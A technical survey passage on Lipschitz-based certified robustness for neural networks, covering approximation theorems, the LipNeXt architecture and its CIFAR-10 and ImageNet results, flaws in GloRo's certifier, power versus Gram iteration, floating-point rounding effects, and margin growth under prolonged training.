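Four months earlier, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) had already used the absolute value as a counterexample in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, which argued that existing Lipschitz bounds were too weak. They criticized the ways of computing the bound, especially multiplying layer norms, but showed that Lipschitz constants themselves could support much stronger guarantees. If all points of different classes are more than c apart, some function with Lipschitz constant 2/c labels every point correctly and is robust up to distance c/2. They found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class, so a robustness radius of 2.29 is possible in principle for those images, about 16 times the usual test radius of 36/255.

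Huster and colleagues' argument against the product bound relies on a measure of how much a function bends. The measure is taken along a line through the input space, and it adds the sizes of all the changes in slope to the absolute slopes at the two ends. For |x| the total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. They proved that, in ℓ∞ distance, a ReLU network with product bound k has a total of at most 2k, so a network that computes |x| has a product bound of at least 2. A zigzag with nine bends and slopes of ±1 has a total of 20, so it requires a product bound of at least 10, although its true Lipschitz constant is 1. The radii certified with the product bound are therefore at most a tenth of those the true constant would give.

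They extended this limit to Euclidean distance by assuming that the spectral norm of a matrix never exceeds its largest row sum of absolute values. This is false for a column of two ones, which has a spectral norm of √2 and a largest row sum of 1. The theorem of Anil and colleagues provides a sound argument for the Euclidean case.

When Huster and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, strengthening the penalty on the product bound eventually stopped improving the certificates, and adding layers helped little. The certificates were about as weak on training images as on test images, which suggested that the networks were not flexible enough to fit the data under this constraint. Huster and colleagues called for "universal Lipschitz networks", which could represent any function with a given Lipschitz constant and still have a tight bound.

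Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output as closely as desired on a bounded region. The proof requires that if the networks can represent two functions, they can also represent their maximum and minimum, and sorting produces both. The result covers Euclidean distance between inputs, but it limits the later layers by their row sums instead of their spectral norms. The construction stacks the matrices of two networks, and stacking two matrices of spectral norm 1 can produce one with norm √2. The proof therefore doesn't carry over to orthogonal layers, and the paper left that case open.

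ReLU also becomes usable if the network has the right skip connections. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, studied residual layers of the form

x − τ · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖₂²

The minus sign and the shared matrix keep the layer's Lipschitz constant from exceeding 1, which a general residual block does not guarantee. With a single input, W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x), which is −|x|. In higher dimensions, a layer with one neuron can reflect one side of a plane onto the other. When the ReLU is inactive, the skip connection passes the input on unchanged, so the layer does not reduce the slope.

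Murari and colleagues proved that networks of such layers can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region. They first showed that the networks can produce the maximum or minimum of several numbers by swapping two at a time. Any piecewise-linear function is a maximum of minimums of linear functions, and piecewise-linear functions can approximate any other 1-Lipschitz function. A second version of the theorem needs only d + 3 neurons per layer for d inputs, if the network also has suitably constrained linear layers between the residual ones.

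These approximation theorems are weaker for image classifiers than they may appear. The first theorem puts no separate limit on the norm of the layer before the residual layers, and its proof doesn't cover earlier networks of this type, which held that norm at 1. In the results for several outputs, the approximating network need not be 1-Lipschitz, and a classifier with ten classes usually has ten outputs. The theorems also don't limit the number of layers or show that training will find the right weights.

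### Corners in the decision boundary

Even an exact Lipschitz constant can leave robust points uncertified. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) gives the example of the score max(x₁, x₂), which has Lipschitz constant 1 and a decision boundary with a right-angled corner at the origin. At the point (0.8, 0.8), the score is 0.8, so the certified radius is 0.8. But the nearest boundary point is the corner, at distance 1.13.

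The points at a fixed distance from a corner of the decision boundary form a rounded curve, but the level curves of a piecewise-linear network are made of straight pieces. ReLU, MinMax and the absolute value all produce piecewise-linear networks. If d flat pieces of the boundary meet at right angles, the certified radius can be too small by a factor of √d. Leino also considers the cube opposite such a corner, with sides equal to the target radius. No point in the cube is certified at that radius, although only the points within that distance of the corner, about 0.25% of the cube in ten dimensions, are not robust.

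More neurons can approximate the rounded curve. On a two-dimensional dataset with one such corner, two hidden neurons were enough to draw a boundary that was robust for every point. But a network with 20 hidden neurons still could not certify every point, and it took 200 to certify nearly all of them. This toy problem doesn't show how many extra neurons an image classifier needs.

Leino proved that Lipschitz certificates can be exact for any decision boundary if functions are not restricted to being piecewise linear. This extends the earlier GloRo theorem from a finite set of points to the whole input space. Leino therefore recommends smooth activation functions that also preserve slope, and suggests that the high certified accuracy of randomized smoothing may come partly from its naturally smooth boundaries.

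### How LipNeXt is built

LipNeXt divides an image into a grid of positions, with a list of numbers, called channels, at each position. Each block applies

σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b)

where X is the input, R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels at each position, S moves some channels to neighbouring positions, and σ is the activation function. The terms p and b are learned constants. Adding a constant does not change the distance between two inputs, and no other step in the block increases it.

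The main computational problem is that every training update requires a matrix exponential. Large networks train with small learning rates, which make the matrix A inside the exponential small, so Hu and colleagues can usually approximate it. If the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05, they use I + A + A²/2. They add the third-power term for norms up to 0.25 and the fourth-power term for norms up to 1, and compute the full exponential only for larger updates. The extra work per update is at most five matrix multiplications.

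For a rotation by 0.03 radians, the shortened series makes the result too long by about one part in ten million, so after 100,000 such updates the norm would be about 1% too large. The procedure therefore replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data, by computing its singular values and setting them all to 1. Without this correction, certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

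Every few steps, the optimizer also moves the weights halfway back to their earlier values, which makes training more stable. The average of two orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal. For example, the average of a 90° rotation to the left and one to the right is the zero matrix. Hu and colleagues therefore return to the earlier matrix, add up the small updates made since then, and apply half of their sum through the exponential.

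Networks normally use convolutions to compare neighbouring parts of an image, but LipNeXt uses shifts because most convolutions shrink some patterns. The 3×3 blur, for example, removes fine detail even though its norm is 1. Hu and colleagues state that a single-channel convolution, on an image that wraps round at the edges, preserves all lengths only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, flips its sign.

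The printed proof has a gap because it uses only the facts that the squared weights must add up to 1 and the weights themselves must add up to 1 or −1. The one-dimensional kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) meets both conditions, and it preserves lengths on an image three pixels wide. The result that a length-preserving kernel has only one nonzero weight holds when the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high for a k×k kernel, which images in practice easily are. To preserve lengths, a kernel must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If it has more than one nonzero weight, we can shift a copy so that its first nonzero weight overlaps the original's last and no other nonzero weights overlap. The product of these two weights is not zero, so the kernel and its copy are not perpendicular.

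LipNeXt shifts a quarter of the channels by one position, one sixteenth in each of the four directions, and leaves the rest in place. With no shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 (accuracy on unaltered images) fell from 85.0% to 62.2%, because the network could not compare neighbouring positions. Shifting all the channels gave 79.0%. Shifts that wrap round at the edges hide where in the image a feature was, so the network adds the learned constant p, which differs from position to position.

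The β-Abs activation takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. It preserves the length of a small step unless the step changes the sign of a channel in that fraction. With β = 0.5, it can reproduce MinMax if we rotate the channels before and after. For the values (1, 3), the first rotation gives (−2, 4)/√2, taking the absolute value of the first channel gives (2, 4)/√2, and the reverse rotation gives (3, 1). The default is β = 0.75. The choice of activation made little difference to certified robust accuracy at 36/255, which was 73.2% with the default, 72.7% with MinMax and 72.5% with β = 1.

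After the last block, LipNeXt combines all the positions by taking the square root of the sum of squares in each channel, which also has Lipschitz constant 1. The network is piecewise linear up to this point, but this operation is curved, so Leino's theorem does not strictly apply to the complete network. LipNeXt is trained with the EMMA loss.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 comparison by Hu and colleagues includes the Cayley network, BRONet and LiResNet, the residual network with linear blocks that the EMMA paper used. It also includes AOL and SLL, whose layers start out less than orthogonal but come close to it during training. The last four columns give percentages of test images, and the radii are Euclidean:

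| Network | Parameters | Generated training data | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | no | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL | 236 million | no | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | 83 million | no | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
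| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without extra data, LipNeXt has the highest certified robust accuracy at the two smaller radii. At 108/255, AOL and SLL are ahead, but they classify far fewer unaltered images correctly. The training loss may explain part of this. Brau and colleagues note that AOL's loss includes a temperature setting, which raises certified accuracy at large radii and lowers clean accuracy.

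The larger LipNeXt network is better than the smaller one on unaltered images and at 36/255, but slightly worse at 72/255 and clearly worse at 108/255. When Hu and colleagues increased the size further, clean accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy fell. They attribute this to overfitting, arguing that the margins a large network learns on 50,000 training images carry over poorly to new ones.

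Training on extra images generated by a diffusion model reduced this problem. The network with 256 million parameters gained 6.0 points at 36/255 and 11.6 points at 108/255, much more than the differences between recent architectures. When both networks use generated data, this LipNeXt network is only 0.9 points ahead of BRONet at 36/255 and 0.4 points at 108/255, with nearly four times as many parameters.

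Brau and colleagues also cite Prach and Lampert (2025), who found that certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises by about 5 percentage points each time the number of training images doubles. At that rate, gaining 20 points would take about 16 times as many images. Brau and colleagues doubt that more data can keep helping indefinitely.

Robust networks still have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks exceed 95%, according to Leino, while LipNeXt reached 85.0% without generated data and its largest version reached 92.7% with it. On CIFAR-100, the network with 256 million parameters reached 57.4% clean accuracy and 44.1% certified accuracy at 36/255 without generated data.

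### ImageNet

ImageNet has long been the main weakness of Lipschitz certificates. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for a radius of 36/255 and for the much larger radius of 1, which is common in work on randomized smoothing:

| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
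| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

At radius 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy was 8.2 points higher than that of LiResNet, the only earlier network with a result in this comparison. At radius 36/255, LipNeXt was 3.6 points ahead of BRONet trained without generated data, but only 0.5 points ahead of BRONet trained with it, despite having 23 times as many parameters. Hu and colleagues did not report results for a LipNeXt trained on generated ImageNet images, so the benefit of combining the two is unknown.

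Aiming for the larger radius lowered clean accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0%. Even the higher figure is slightly below the roughly 59% that a single AlexNet reached on ImageNet in 2012, although AlexNet's product bound gave no useful certificates.

Larger networks continued to perform better. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the number of channels, which gives about 16 times as many parameters, raised certified robust accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding blocks helped less, and going from 64 to 128 blocks brought no gain. With one billion parameters, 32 blocks worked best.

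Training was fast for the network's size because the layers need only matrix multiplications and shifts. One pass through ImageNet took the two-billion-parameter network the equivalent of 17.8 minutes on a machine with eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet. Part of this speed comes from using 16-bit numbers, a precision at which LiResNet sometimes failed numerically. Brau and colleagues caution that, at this precision, the Lipschitz constant of 1 depends on the arithmetic of the whole training pipeline as well as on the final certification step.

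### Why LipNeXt does not use attention

Transformers are the usual choice for networks with billions of parameters, but their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. An attention layer receives a list of vectors, called tokens, and replaces each one with a weighted average. In the simplest case, with one number per token and no learned weights, the new value of token i is

yᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼxⱼ, where pᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(xᵢxⱼ)

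A self-attention layer averages its tokens with weights that also depend on the tokens. Suppose the three tokens are 0, t and −t. The first token gives equal weight to all three, so its output is 0. If we increase the first token slightly, the weight of t rises and that of −t falls, and the output changes (2t² + 1)/3 times as much as the input. This factor is 67 for t = 10 and about 6,667 for t = 100, and it grows without limit, so no single constant bounds how much the layer can stretch distances.

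Brau and colleagues describe several ways to change attention. One replaces the product xᵢxⱼ with the negative squared distance between the two tokens after separate linear maps. This gives a finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. LipsFormer instead compares the directions of the tokens, so their lengths no longer affect the attention weights.

Another option is to limit the input. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) builds a residual attention layer that is 1-Lipschitz in each token on a bounded region, provided its step size falls within a range that depends on that region. Pixel values are bounded, so an image network can meet this condition, but every later attention layer also needs a known limit on its inputs. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those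 of convolutional networks. Like a transformer, LipNeXt alternates between mixing positions and mixing channels, but it mixes positions with shifts instead of attention.

### Beyond image classification

In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) used 1-Lipschitz layers to certify networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. Each pixel has its own certified radius. An attack of size ε can change the classes of several pixels at once only if the squares of their radii add up to no more than ε². Adding up the squares, starting with the least robust pixel, therefore gives a limit on how many pixels can change class. If every pixel had a radius of 0.1, an attack of size 1 could change at most 100 of them. Certifying an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels took less than 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than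 randomized smoothing.

*LipSSD* (July 2026) uses orthogonal convolutions in a network that locates objects in images. It keeps all singular values near 1, since limiting only the largest would let the smaller ones weaken the gradients during training. Its convolutions use parameterized kernels. Brau and colleagues say it is still an open question whether training can instead update a convolution's kernel directly along the manifold, as LipNeXt does with its matrices.

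## GloRo's certifier: when the computed number is not a lower bound

If a program underestimates a network's Lipschitz constant, the radius it computes can exceed the input margin. The published code for GloRo networks, which learn to abstain when they cannot certify their answer, had this problem.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, discovered that the number GloRo's certifier computes is not always a lower bound while they were writing a certifier whose correctness a computer could check. They trained an ordinary MNIST network, rescaled its weights and ran GloRo's certifier on it, which gave a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. GloRo's developers had reached only 62.8% with robust training. But Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test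 images, so the network's true robust accuracy was at most about 13%.

### The flaws in the code

Tobler and colleagues produced the false result by repeatedly halving the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubling those of the last. This has almost no effect on what the network computes or on the product of its layer norms. But GloRo's code estimated the norm of every layer except the last by power iteration, which rescales a vector to length 1 after each multiplication by W and its transpose. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to the length it divided by.

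The addition makes no practical difference when the length is near 1. But if a layer starts with norm 1 and is halved fifteen times, its norm falls to 2⁻¹⁵. One step of power iteration then produces a vector of length 2⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻⁹. The code divides this vector by about twice its length, so the vector shrinks at every further step, and the estimated norm can fall far below the true one. In a toy network whose first layer had a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the estimate was 6% too low.

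A second bug affected inputs whose highest scores were tied. To find the winning class's strongest rival, the code excluded every class with the highest score, so in a tie it excluded the rival too. An input with scores (0, 0) lies on the decision boundary and has an input margin of zero, but the code certified it at every radius. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing.

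The third flaw came from rounding. With weights near 10⁻³⁸, about the smallest that 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent at full precision, the code computed Lipschitz constants of zero and certified everything.

The theorem behind GloRo is still correct. It assumes exact arithmetic, a true upper bound on every norm and a comparison with every rival class, and the code guaranteed none of these. Someone could exploit this by publishing a network with a false robustness figure that GloRo's certifier would confirm.

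Tobler and colleagues reported the two bugs to the developers, who do not appear to have published a reply. In November 2026, the package page that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson maintain for *gloro* still offered version 1.1.1. Safety CLI's *Gloro* page lists no fix for either bug among the changes in that version. The source code changed in August 2025, according to OpenTrain, an index of research code, so it may contain a fix that the package lacks.

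### Power iteration approaches the norm from below

Power iteration can give a false certificate even without a bug. It estimates the spectral norm of W by measuring how much W stretches one particular vector. This estimate is never more than the true norm, so stopping early can make the radius too large.

Take W = diag(1, 0.9), which has spectral norm 1, and start with a vector whose two entries are equal. W stretches it by √((1 + 0.9²)/2) = 0.951. Each step of power iteration multiplies the first entry by 1 and the second by 0.9² = 0.81, apart from the rescaling:

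1. After one step the vector points along (1, 0.81), and W stretches it by √((1 + 0.729²)/(1 + 0.81²)) = 0.962.
2. After two steps it points along (1, 0.656), and the stretch is 0.971.
3. After three steps it points along (1, 0.531), and the stretch is 0.979.

Suppose a classifier uses the first entry of Wx as its score. The input (1, 0) has a score of 1 and is at distance 1 from the decision boundary. If we stop after two steps, the computed radius is 1/0.971 = 1.03, which is more than the true distance. With ten layers like W, the estimated product would be 0.971¹⁰ = 0.745, and the radius would be about a third too large.

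Convergence is slow here because the singular values are close together, so each step does little to remove the unwanted direction. *How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?* (2025) constructs matrices in which one singular value is only slightly larger than all the others. For a network with 27 such layers and 65,536 input dimensions, reducing the total error to 10% takes at least 1,000 steps per layer, and 1% takes at least 10,000.

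These matrices are deliberately difficult, but the article argues that training may produce similar ones, because training optimizes the network against the estimate instead of the true norm. The article also proves that the relative error after k steps is at most (1 + ln(1/t² − 1))/(2k), where t² is the share of the starting vector's squared length that lies in the most-stretched direction, provided t² is at most one half. For t² = 1/65,536, the average for a random vector in 65,536 dimensions, about 600 steps bring the estimate for a single layer within 1% of the true norm. A random vector may have a smaller t, so a correction based on this formula is valid only with a chosen probability.

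### Gram iteration approaches it from above

*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) introduced a method that gives an upper bound on the spectral norm of W at every step. It replaces W by WᵀW, whose spectral norm is the square of the original, and repeats this n times. The Frobenius norm of the final matrix is at least as large as its spectral norm, so taking the square root of that Frobenius norm n times gives the bound.

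The bound tightens quickly because each squaring widens the ratio between the singular values. For diag(1, 0.9), the first two replacements are diag(1, 0.81) and diag(1, 0.656). The second has Frobenius norm 1.196, and taking two square roots gives 1.046. The radii below are for the input at distance 1 from the decision boundary:

| Steps | Norm from power iteration | Radius | Norm from Gram iteration | Radius |
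|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.951 | 1.051 | 1.345 | 0.743 |
| 1 | 0.962 | 1.040 | 1.134 | 0.882 |
| 2 | 0.971 | 1.030 | 1.046 | 0.956 |
| 3 | 0.979 | 1.022 | 1.011 | 0.989 |
| 4 | 0.985 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.999 |

Every radius from power iteration is too large, while those from Gram iteration are all valid. After four steps, Gram iteration is also much closer to the true norm. Each of its steps takes more computation, though, because it multiplies two matrices rather than a matrix and a vector. The extra computation is acceptable because a certifier computes the norms only once, after training.

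The iterations are necessary because the plain Frobenius norm is too loose. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found that simple formulas like it overestimate each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16. The product of these estimates over all the layers of a network was 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ times too large, which would leave no useful certificates.

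### What the verified program guarantees

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a language with an automatic prover that checks whether code meets its stated specification. They proved that if the program certifies an output at radius ε, then for any input that produces this output, every other input within Euclidean distance ε has the same label. The proof covers the computation of the norms and the final comparison of scores. It assumes some standard mathematical facts, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the rule that the norm of WᵀW is the square of the norm of W.

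The program calculates with exact fractions. To keep them short, it cuts off each matrix entry after 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the part it discarded. For square roots, it repeatedly replaces a guess r for √x with (r + x/r)/2. If the first guess is too high, later guesses never fall below the true root, so stopping early still gives an upper bound. For √2, the guesses starting from 2 are 2, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422.

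Tobler and colleagues tested the program on three networks that they had trained with GloRo's method. The last two columns compare its certified robust accuracy with the figure from GloRo's own code:

| Dataset | Hidden layers | Clean accuracy | Radius | Time to compute norms | Verified program | GloRo's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 98.4% | 0.3 | 17 minutes | 95.40% | 95.41% |
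| Fashion-MNIST | 12 | 89.1% | 0.25 | 20 minutes | 79.54% | 79.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.7% | 0.141 | 19 hours | 35.95% | 36.17% |

The figures from the two programs differ by at most 0.22 percentage points, so the flaws barely mattered for unmanipulated networks. Once the norms are known, certifying an output takes about 8 milliseconds.

The program's main limitation is that it handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. The 57.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is far below the 85.0% that LipNeXt reached without extra data. Tobler and colleagues expect that adding biases would be straightforward and that convolutions may be possible.

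### What rounding does to the theorem

The verified program avoids rounding in its calculations, but the network it certifies still rounds. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so each operation can be wrong by about one part in 17 million. The theorem applies to a network with exact arithmetic, which computes a slightly different function from the network that runs.

Increasing the Lipschitz constant by a safety factor does not solve this, because a function that rounds has no finite Lipschitz constant. Rounding to one decimal place sends 0.0499 to 0 and 0.0501 to 0.1, which multiplies the distance between them by 500. This factor grows without limit as the two inputs approach 0.05 from either side.

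Murray, who had helped to write the verified certifier, looked for false certificates caused by rounding in the network. For each of the three networks in the table, a search found 30 pairs of inputs that disproved a certificate. Their radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, too small to matter in practice. An attack on the certified test images at the radii in the table found no altered image with a different label.

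The result changed when Murray altered the networks to make rounding worse. The altered MNIST network adds 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracts the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But 32-bit numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so a neuron with the value 3.14 becomes 1,000,003.125, and subtracting the million leaves 3.125. The output layer then adds further errors as it multiplies and sums these large numbers.

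The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the verified certifier certified 9,549 of them at radius 0.3. Murray disproved 24 of these certificates. For similarly altered Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the attack disproved 204 (2.5%) and 370 (7.9%) certificates. These counts are minimums, since the attack may have missed others.

Murray's solution keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds a separate allowance for rounding. It certifies an image if, for every rival class,

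output margin > K·ε + E₁ + E₂

where K bounds how quickly the gap between the two scores can change, E₁ bounds the rounding error in that gap at the image itself, and E₂ bounds it at every point within distance ε. The check also requires proof that no number in the calculation becomes too large for the computer to represent. It rejected every certificate that Murray had disproved.

On the unaltered networks, this allowance reduced certified robust accuracy from 95.40% to 95.17% on MNIST, from 79.54% to 78.47% on Fashion-MNIST, and from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR-10. Measuring the actual rounding errors against a 64-bit run of the network raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%.

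The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes from the data more than from the size of the network. The bound on the rounding error grows with the norm of the input, which for CIFAR-10 is about 207 times the certified radius. On a set of handwritten characters where this ratio was 35, a network with the same hidden layers lost only 1.2 percentage points of its certified images.

Murray also replaced exact fractions in the Gram iteration with 64-bit numbers and a running bound on their rounding error. This cut the time to compute the CIFAR-10 network's norms from many hours to 19.5 seconds. A computer has checked the mathematical proofs, but not the Python program that implements them.

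### Low precision and LipNeXt

LipNeXt, the network whose layers preserve distances, trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant binary digits, so a single operation can be wrong by up to one part in 256. Murray tested float16, which has 11 significant binary digits and relative errors one-eighth as large. In float16, the search disproved certificates at radii of up to about 0.009, and the new check could not certify any image. Many processors add up 16-bit products in 32-bit precision, which reduces the error, but Murray's analysis does not yet cover this.

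Low precision can also change the Lipschitz constant. The matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) is a rotation, so its norm is 1. The bfloat16 values nearest to 0.6 and 0.8 are 0.6015625 and 0.80078125, and the rounded matrix has norm 1.0016. A chain of 100 such matrices would stretch distances by a factor of 1.17, so a radius based on a constant of 1 could be 17% too large. Hu and colleagues set all the singular values back to 1 after every pass through the data, but storing the corrected matrices in bfloat16 would round them again.

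Instead of assuming that each norm is 1, a certifier could apply Gram iteration to the stored matrices and divide the margin by the product of the resulting norms. It would still have to allow separately for rounding in the network's calculations, and Murray's theory does not cover LipNeXt's final pooling step, which takes square roots. Alternatively, the network could be trained in low precision, then run and certified in 64-bit arithmetic, where Murray's check lost no certificates on the fully connected networks. The guarantee would not extend to a faster 16-bit copy of the network.

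## Dividing by the norm of all weights: an MNIST network trained to near-zero loss

Once a network fits all its training data, further ordinary training tends to increase its output margins relative to the norm of its weights, although the loss contains no term for robustness. Lyu and Li proved this for a broad class of networks, then trained an MNIST network until its loss was about 10⁻⁸⁸² to see whether it became more robust.

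### Homogeneous networks and the normalized margin

Let θ be the list of all the weights in a network and ‖θ‖ its Euclidean length. Multiplying all the weights of an L-layer ReLU network without biases by a positive number α multiplies every output by α^L. A network that scales in this way is called homogeneous of order L. The scaling still holds if the first layer has biases, because multiplying that layer's weights and biases by α multiplies its output by α. It generally fails if later layers have biases.

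The normalized margin is the smallest output margin in the training data divided by ‖θ‖^L. Scaling up the weights doesn't change it, so it depends only on the direction of θ. In the hand-worked network with W₁ = diag(2, 1) and w₂ = (1, −2), the squared weights add up to 10 and L is 2, so ‖θ‖^L is 10. The output margin at x = (3, 1) is 4, which gives a normalized margin of 4/10 = 0.4 at that point.

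Dividing by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms gave 0.8 for the same input. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, ‖θ‖^L is at least L^(L/2) times that product, with equality when all layers have the same norm, as here. For a fully connected ReLU network with two classes, the normalized margin is therefore also a lower bound on the input margin, but a looser one than the Frobenius bound. For networks with several layers, Lyu and Li recommend dividing by the product of the layer norms, and did so in their main measurements.

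### What training does after it has fitted the data

The theorem applies to gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It requires a homogeneous network and a loss that falls exponentially as the output margin grows, such as cross-entropy. The training loss must also, at some point, have fallen low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly.

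For two classes and the exponential loss, write qₙ for the output margin of example n. The loss is the sum of exp(−qₙ) over all examples, and the smoothed normalized margin is

log(1/loss) / ‖θ‖^L

The smoothed normalized margin is close to the normalized margin because the example with the smallest output margin dominates the loss. If two examples have margins of 5 and 7 and ‖θ‖^L is 10, the normalized margin is 5/10 = 0.5. The loss is e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁷ = 0.00765, and its negative log is 4.87, so the smoothed version is 4.87/10 = 0.487. With N examples, the two differ by at most log N / ‖θ‖^L, which approaches zero as the weights grow.

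Lyu and Li proved that the smoothed margin never decreases once the loss is low enough. Their proof splits each movement of θ into a part that lengthens it and a part that turns it. Lengthening alone raises all the output margins in proportion to ‖θ‖^L, which reduces the loss. Gradient flow moves θ in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, so it turns θ only where turning reduces the loss further. Lyu and Li show that log(1/loss) then grows faster than ‖θ‖^L.

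As the loss approaches zero, the weights grow without limit, but very slowly. After time t, ‖θ‖ is of order (log t)^(1/L). Each correctly classified example contributes a gradient proportional to its loss, so the weights move less as the fit improves.

For gradient descent with finite steps, the theorem assumes a small enough learning rate and a network that is smooth in its weights. The smoothness assumption excludes ReLU networks, although they behaved the same way in experiments.

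### Where the weights end up

The direction of θ approaches a candidate solution to this problem:

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to qₙ ≥ 1 for every training example

Solving it is equivalent to finding the direction with the largest normalized margin. Any network that fits the data can be rescaled until its smallest output margin is exactly 1, and the network whose θ then has the smallest norm has the largest normalized margin.

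The candidate solutions are KKT points, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. A point θ qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. Every output margin is at least 1.
2. θ is a weighted sum of the gradients of the output margins with respect to the weights, and no coefficient in the sum is negative.
3. Examples with an output margin above 1 have a coefficient of zero.

Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study a network small enough to check these conditions by hand. It has one input, two hidden neurons and fixed output weights:

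f(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂)

The training data are x = 1 with a positive label and x = −1 with a negative one. At the KKT point, w₁ = b₁ = b₂ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.5, so f(x) = x between the two examples and both output margins are 1. With respect to θ = (w₁, b₁, w₂, b₂), the gradient of the output margin is (1, 1, 0, 0) at x = 1 and (0, 0, −1, 1) at x = −1. Half the sum of these gradients is θ, so all three conditions hold. The decision boundary is at 0, midway between the examples, so both have an input margin of 1, the largest possible.

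A KKT point always has the largest normalized margin for a linear classifier, but for a deeper network it may not even be a local optimum, because the KKT conditions only rule out first-order improvements from small changes in θ.

Lyu and Li left open whether the direction of a ReLU network's weights converges, and they constructed a smooth homogeneous function for which the direction circles forever. According to *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026), Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved convergence for a class of functions that includes the usual networks, and Wang and others (2021) found that Adam, a widely used alternative to plain gradient descent, is biased towards the same kind of margin.

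### Ten thousand passes through MNIST

Lyu and Li's MNIST network has two convolutional and two fully connected layers, with biases only in the first layer. Trained with a constant learning rate of 0.01, it fitted the training set after about 100 epochs (passes through the data). After 10,000 epochs, its normalized margin was still only about 0.00018.

To speed this up, they divided the learning rate by the current loss, so that steps stayed large as the gradients shrank. They raised the rate's multiplier by 15% after every epoch in which the loss fell. Otherwise they lowered it by 7% and ran the epoch again. The loss soon became too small for 64-bit numbers to represent, so the program kept track of its logarithm. The table shows the same network at five stages of this faster training:

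| Epochs | Training loss | Normalized margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0000565 | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0000950 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.000130 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.000461 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

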